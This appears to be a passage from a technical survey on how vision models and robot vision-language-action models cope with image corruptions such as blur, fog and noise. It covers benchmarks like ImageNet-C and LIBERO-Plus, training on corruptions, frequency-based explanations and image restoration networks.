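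One solution is to photograph images that already have labels. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 ImageNet pictures. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the pictures were shown on a monitor with the room lights on or off, and a later version uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Both versions combine three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) with three apertures and three sensitivity settings.

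Those settings probably produce little motion blur or defocus. There is no motion blur when the camera and the picture are both still, however long the exposure, and a flat picture in focus stays sharp at any aperture. The settings mainly change brightness and noise, since the longest exposure collects 250 times as much light as the shortest.

*Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur* (2024) comes closer to real motion blur. It uses video of 35 objects moving in front of a camera, recorded at 240 frames per second. The movement is real, but software still creates the blur by averaging up to 200 consecutive frames. The resulting 13,093 images contain curved and accelerating movements that a straight-line kernel can't reproduce. Since the original frames exist too, a researcher could apply ImageNet-C's kernel to single frames and check whether models rank in the same order on both versions.

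### Zoom blur and glass blur

None of these test sets has a separate group of photographs taken through textured glass or while the lens was zooming. Some of the Flickr photographs may show zoom blur, but the published results don't report them separately. It is therefore unknown whether a model's score on synthetic zoom blur or glass blur predicts its performance on the real effect. For robots, this is unknown for all five corruptions in LIBERO-Plus, because the benchmark has no real counterpart for any of them.

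The method behind ImageNet-ES would work for both zoom blur and glass blur. A camera with a motorised lens could zoom during a long exposure of a printed ImageNet picture, and in a second series, a pane of frosted glass could stand between the camera and the print. Each photograph would keep the original picture's label. A flat print would suit zoom blur particularly well because a zooming lens and an approaching camera both enlarge every part of it by the same factor, as the algorithm assumes. For glass blur, moving the pane closer to the print would reduce the distortion, so the distance between them could set the severity.

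## Training on corruptions and restoring images

A model's score under blur or fog depends partly on its training images. A model trained on disc blur may do well on disc blur but still fail when there is a raindrop on the lens, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

The rule is meant to stop developers who know the test corruptions from simply adding them to the training images, a shortcut that Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) describe in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Researchers therefore usually remove the test corruptions from their training recipes, but it isn't always clear what to remove. Rusak, Schott and colleagues give the example of AugMix in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. AugMix's developers left out changes in contrast, brightness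 and colour but kept posterising, which reduces the number of brightness steps and can look like JPEG compression, one of the 15 test corruptions.

### Training on one blur and testing on another

Vasiljevic and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained on sharp photographs and trained it for three more passes over the ImageNet training set, this time with some or all of the photographs blurred. The table shows how often the right category was among the network's top five predictions:

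| Test images | No extra training | Sharp and disc of radius 8 | Sharp and discs of radius 2 to 8 | Sharp and camera shake | Only disc of radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.0% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Disc, radius 4 | 81.5% | 85.4% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 67.0% |
| Disc, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.9% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 79.6% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
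| Horizontal line, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

Training on one type of blur carries over only partly to others. Training on disc-shaped defocus blur recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to camera shake but slightly lowers accuracy on straight motion blur. Training on camera shake helps with all of these blurs, perhaps because some of its random curved paths are nearly straight.

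Training data needs to include sharp images as well as blurred ones. A network trained only on blurred images fails on most sharp photographs, while adding sharp images lowers its performance on the blur it trained for by only half a point.

### When training images resemble the test

Even when the test corruption is left out of training, the training images may still include alterations that resemble it. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on small CIFAR-10 images, using one basic type of alteration for each network, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. The networks trained with geometric alterations, such as sideways shifts, clearly beat the network trained on clean images, but those trained with colour changes did not.

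The reason is that the training method overlays several altered copies of the same picture. Averaging an image with copies shifted by 2 and 4 pixels is the same as applying a coarse motion blur, with a kernel that has a third of its weight at each of 0, 2 and 4 pixels.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use a network trained on ordinary images. For each alteration, they record how much it changes the output of the network's last hidden layer, averaged over a set of images. This gives a list of numbers $f$ for every alteration. The minimal sample distance is the distance from the average corruption to the closest of the sampled training alterations:

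$$
d=\min_{a}\;\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|
$$

Suppose $f$ has only two numbers, the average corruption lies at (3, 4), and three training alterations lie at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−5, 1). The distances are 5, 1 and 8.5, so the minimal sample distance is 1, although the average of the three alterations is 4.5 away. The minimum is the better guide because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

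One study compared 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, measuring the distance between the altered training images and the corrupted test images. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so training on more similar images generally went with fewer mistakes. But distance predicted errors poorly for brightness, and it didn't predict errors on fog for AutoAugment, a training method with automatically chosen alterations.

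Glass blur behaved more like noise than like a blur. It was close to Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to square patches of the training images. This supports the idea that glass blur is hard because of its grain as well as its loss of detail.

#### A second set of corruptions

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ (with a bar over the C). They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C and adjusted their strength until an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 made about as many mistakes on both sets. These are the error rates for ResNet-50 with different training:

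| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

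Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage on the new set of corruptions. Five models that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as more training data or a different architecture, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder in general.

Results on ImageNet-C alone do not justify a claim of "general robustness", since part of the improvement may come from training images that happen to resemble the test images. Some of the improvement is real, because AugMix and DeepAugment still help on the new set of ten corruptions. But ten is a small sample, and without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be no better than ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues recommend using one group of corruption types to develop a method and a dissimilar group for the final test.

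### Why training on noise can make fog harder

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain some of these trade-offs by spatial frequency. (This is not the team behind SimpleMemVLA.) They subtract the clean image $x$ from the corrupted image $C(x)$ and measure how much of the difference is fine detail:

$$
\text{high-frequency share}=\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2}
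$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The share is relatively large for random noise and for many blurs, which remove fine detail. It is small for fog and for a loss of contrast, which mostly change broad areas of light and dark.

Adding random noise to training images makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend more on broad shapes. This helps when noise or blur damages the detail, but it can hurt in fog, which damages the broad pattern of brightness. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding noise of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images. Under the lowest-frequency noise, an ordinary network made less than half as many mistakes as networks trained with random noise or on adversarial examples. Under high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did far worse. As predicted, filtering fine detail out of the images before they reached the network improved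 results for noise and blur and worsened them for fog and contrast.

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise" with the same average strength as real ImageNet-C-style fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. Its accuracy on fog fell at all five levels:

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
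|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| With fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The fog formula suggests why. With transmission $t$, brightest value $m$ and fog map $F$, the difference between the foggy and the clean image is

$$
\text{out}-x=(1-t)(mF-x).
$$

The difference between the corrupted and clean images includes the clean image with a minus sign, which reduces contrast. Random noise doesn't depend on the image in this way. It adds a pattern but leaves the scene at full contrast, so training on it doesn't expose a network to faint scenes.

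Rusak and colleagues got better results from noise training. They added strong Gaussian noise to half of the training images and left the rest clean. ResNet-50's average accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that aren't noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after). Accuracy on fog may still have fallen, since 47.1% is an average, but noise training clearly doesn't have to reduce robustness overall. Adversarial training lowered the same average to 32.0%, with especially large losses on fog and contrast.

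Yin and colleagues tested convolutional networks, so the trade-off may differ in the large transformer models that control robots. A direct test would be to train one robot model with added noise and another without, then compare them on LIBERO-Plus fog and blur separately.

### Robot models trained on altered images

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on altered LIBERO tasks. They replayed the original demonstrations in changed scenes and kept the successful runs, over 20,000 in total. About 4,000 of the runs they collected had corrupted images. Such data are easy to make because the replayed movements don't depend on the camera images.

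Success on the LIBERO-Plus noise tasks rose from 78.6% to 89.3%, which halved the number of failures. The lower figure is for an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO suites together. Fei and colleagues don't report how the newly trained model does on unaltered tasks, so it is unknown whether the training made it worse on clean images. The training also covered new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds, distracting objects and instructions, and it continued for 100,000 steps, either of which may explain some of the improvement on noise.

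The corruption settings in training differed from those in the test, so the experiment is a fair test of new strengths of blur and fog, but not of new types of corruption.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, choose the training corruption automatically. At each step, their method alters the input in one way, for example with noise, blur, a rotated image or a reworded instruction, and trains the model to produce the same movement as before. It picks the alteration $i$ with the highest value of

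$$
r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}
$$

where $r_i$ is how much the alteration has recently increased the training error, $n$ is the number of steps so far, $n_i$ is how often the method has picked this alteration, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $n$ is 100. A harmful alteration with $r=0.5$ and 50 picks gets 0.80, while a milder one with $r=0.2$ and 5 picks gets 1.16. The method picks the second, because it has too little evidence to dismiss it. RobustVLA also trains against small worst-case errors in the movements themselves.

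| Condition | π0 | π0 with randomly chosen alterations | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| "Motion blur" | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Average of 17 alterations | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

Success on clean images drops by half a point. But the "motion blur" is a round Gaussian blur with a sigma of 1 pixel, the same sigma as the weakest defocus setting in LIBERO-Plus. This blur hardly affected π0 to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about strong or directional blur. OpenVLA had more room for improvement, and Guo and colleagues raised its success rate under the same blur from 59.3% to 80.9%.

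A model can score better under corruption without learning to handle corruption. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner, a language model that decides which skills a separate robot control model should carry out. The planner didn't train on LIBERO-Plus, yet success on its noise tasks rose from 17.2% to 73.0%. Success in the other six categories also rose by 48 to 55 points, so the planner mostly got better at the tasks in general.

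### Restoring the image first

Another approach restores the input images without changing the robot model. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) place a separate network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer, between the camera and the model. They trained it on 48,660 pairs of clean and corrupted simulator images. The training rewards a low average pixel error, a high SSIM and an output that a second network classifies as clean. Restoring an image takes 10 to 50 milliseconds.

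The table gives success rates without and with restoration. SmolVLA is a small robot control model, and Meta-World is another set of simulated tasks.

| Condition | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% → 89% | 43% → 33% | 58% → 47% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% → 89% | 16% → 11% | 33% → 41% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% → 79% | 13% → 4% | 28% → 35% |
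| Black lines over half the image | 2% → 87% | 0% → 3% | 21% → 32% |
| Water drops | 68% → 87% | 11% → 15% | 40% → 43% |

For π0.5, restoration makes almost useless images usable and barely lowers performance on clean ones. For SmolVLA, it lowers performance on clean images by 10 or 11 points, and on LIBERO the restored images often lead to worse results than the corrupted ones. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest restoring images only when the system detects a corruption, which would protect clean performance as long as the detector rarely gives false alarms.

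The recovery from the black square may not carry over to new scenes. The square hides the centre of the picture completely, so the network has to fill it in from what it learned about similar scenes, and its training images came from the same benchmark tasks. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it might draw a plausible table where there is actually a cup.

The study doesn't test any of the five corruptions in LIBERO-Plus, and restoring them poses different problems. Even with a perfectly known fog map, recovering the scene means dividing by the transmission:

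$$
x=\frac{\text{out}-(1-t)\,mF}{t}
$$

Removing fog involves dividing by $t$, the fraction of the original image's contrast that remains. At ImageNet-C's level 5, where $t$ is 25%, this makes rounding errors and sensor noise four times as large. Defocus completely erases stripes of some widths, so a restoration network's output for them can only be a guess. For classification, Vasiljevic and colleagues found that deblurring images first, even with the exact blur kernel, worked less well than training the classifier on a mixture of sharp and blurred images.

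### Preparing for known damage and testing for unknown damage

Whether training on a corruption is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to find out. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism of ImageNet-C for assuming that a model has "zero prior knowledge" of the corruptions, even when the same one keeps recurring. That assumption is too pessimistic for many real systems. If condensation forms on a warehouse robot's camera every morning, its developers should train on images with condensation. They should then test on new tasks with the same kind of condensation, and on clear images to check that performance hasn't dropped.

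To estimate how the robot will cope with image corruptions nobody anticipated, the developers have to keep whole families of corruptions out of training, along with any similar ones. Training on disc-shaped defocus and testing on Gaussian blur would be a poor test, because the two affect broad shapes almost identically. Training on the four blurs and testing on fog would be more informative.

The same score can't measure both how well a model handles corruptions it trained on and how well it handles new ones, so published tables need to show what each model trained on. Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets if the model trained on a corruption used in the test. Liu and colleagues label the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on LIBERO-Plus data and exclude it when marking the best result in each category.
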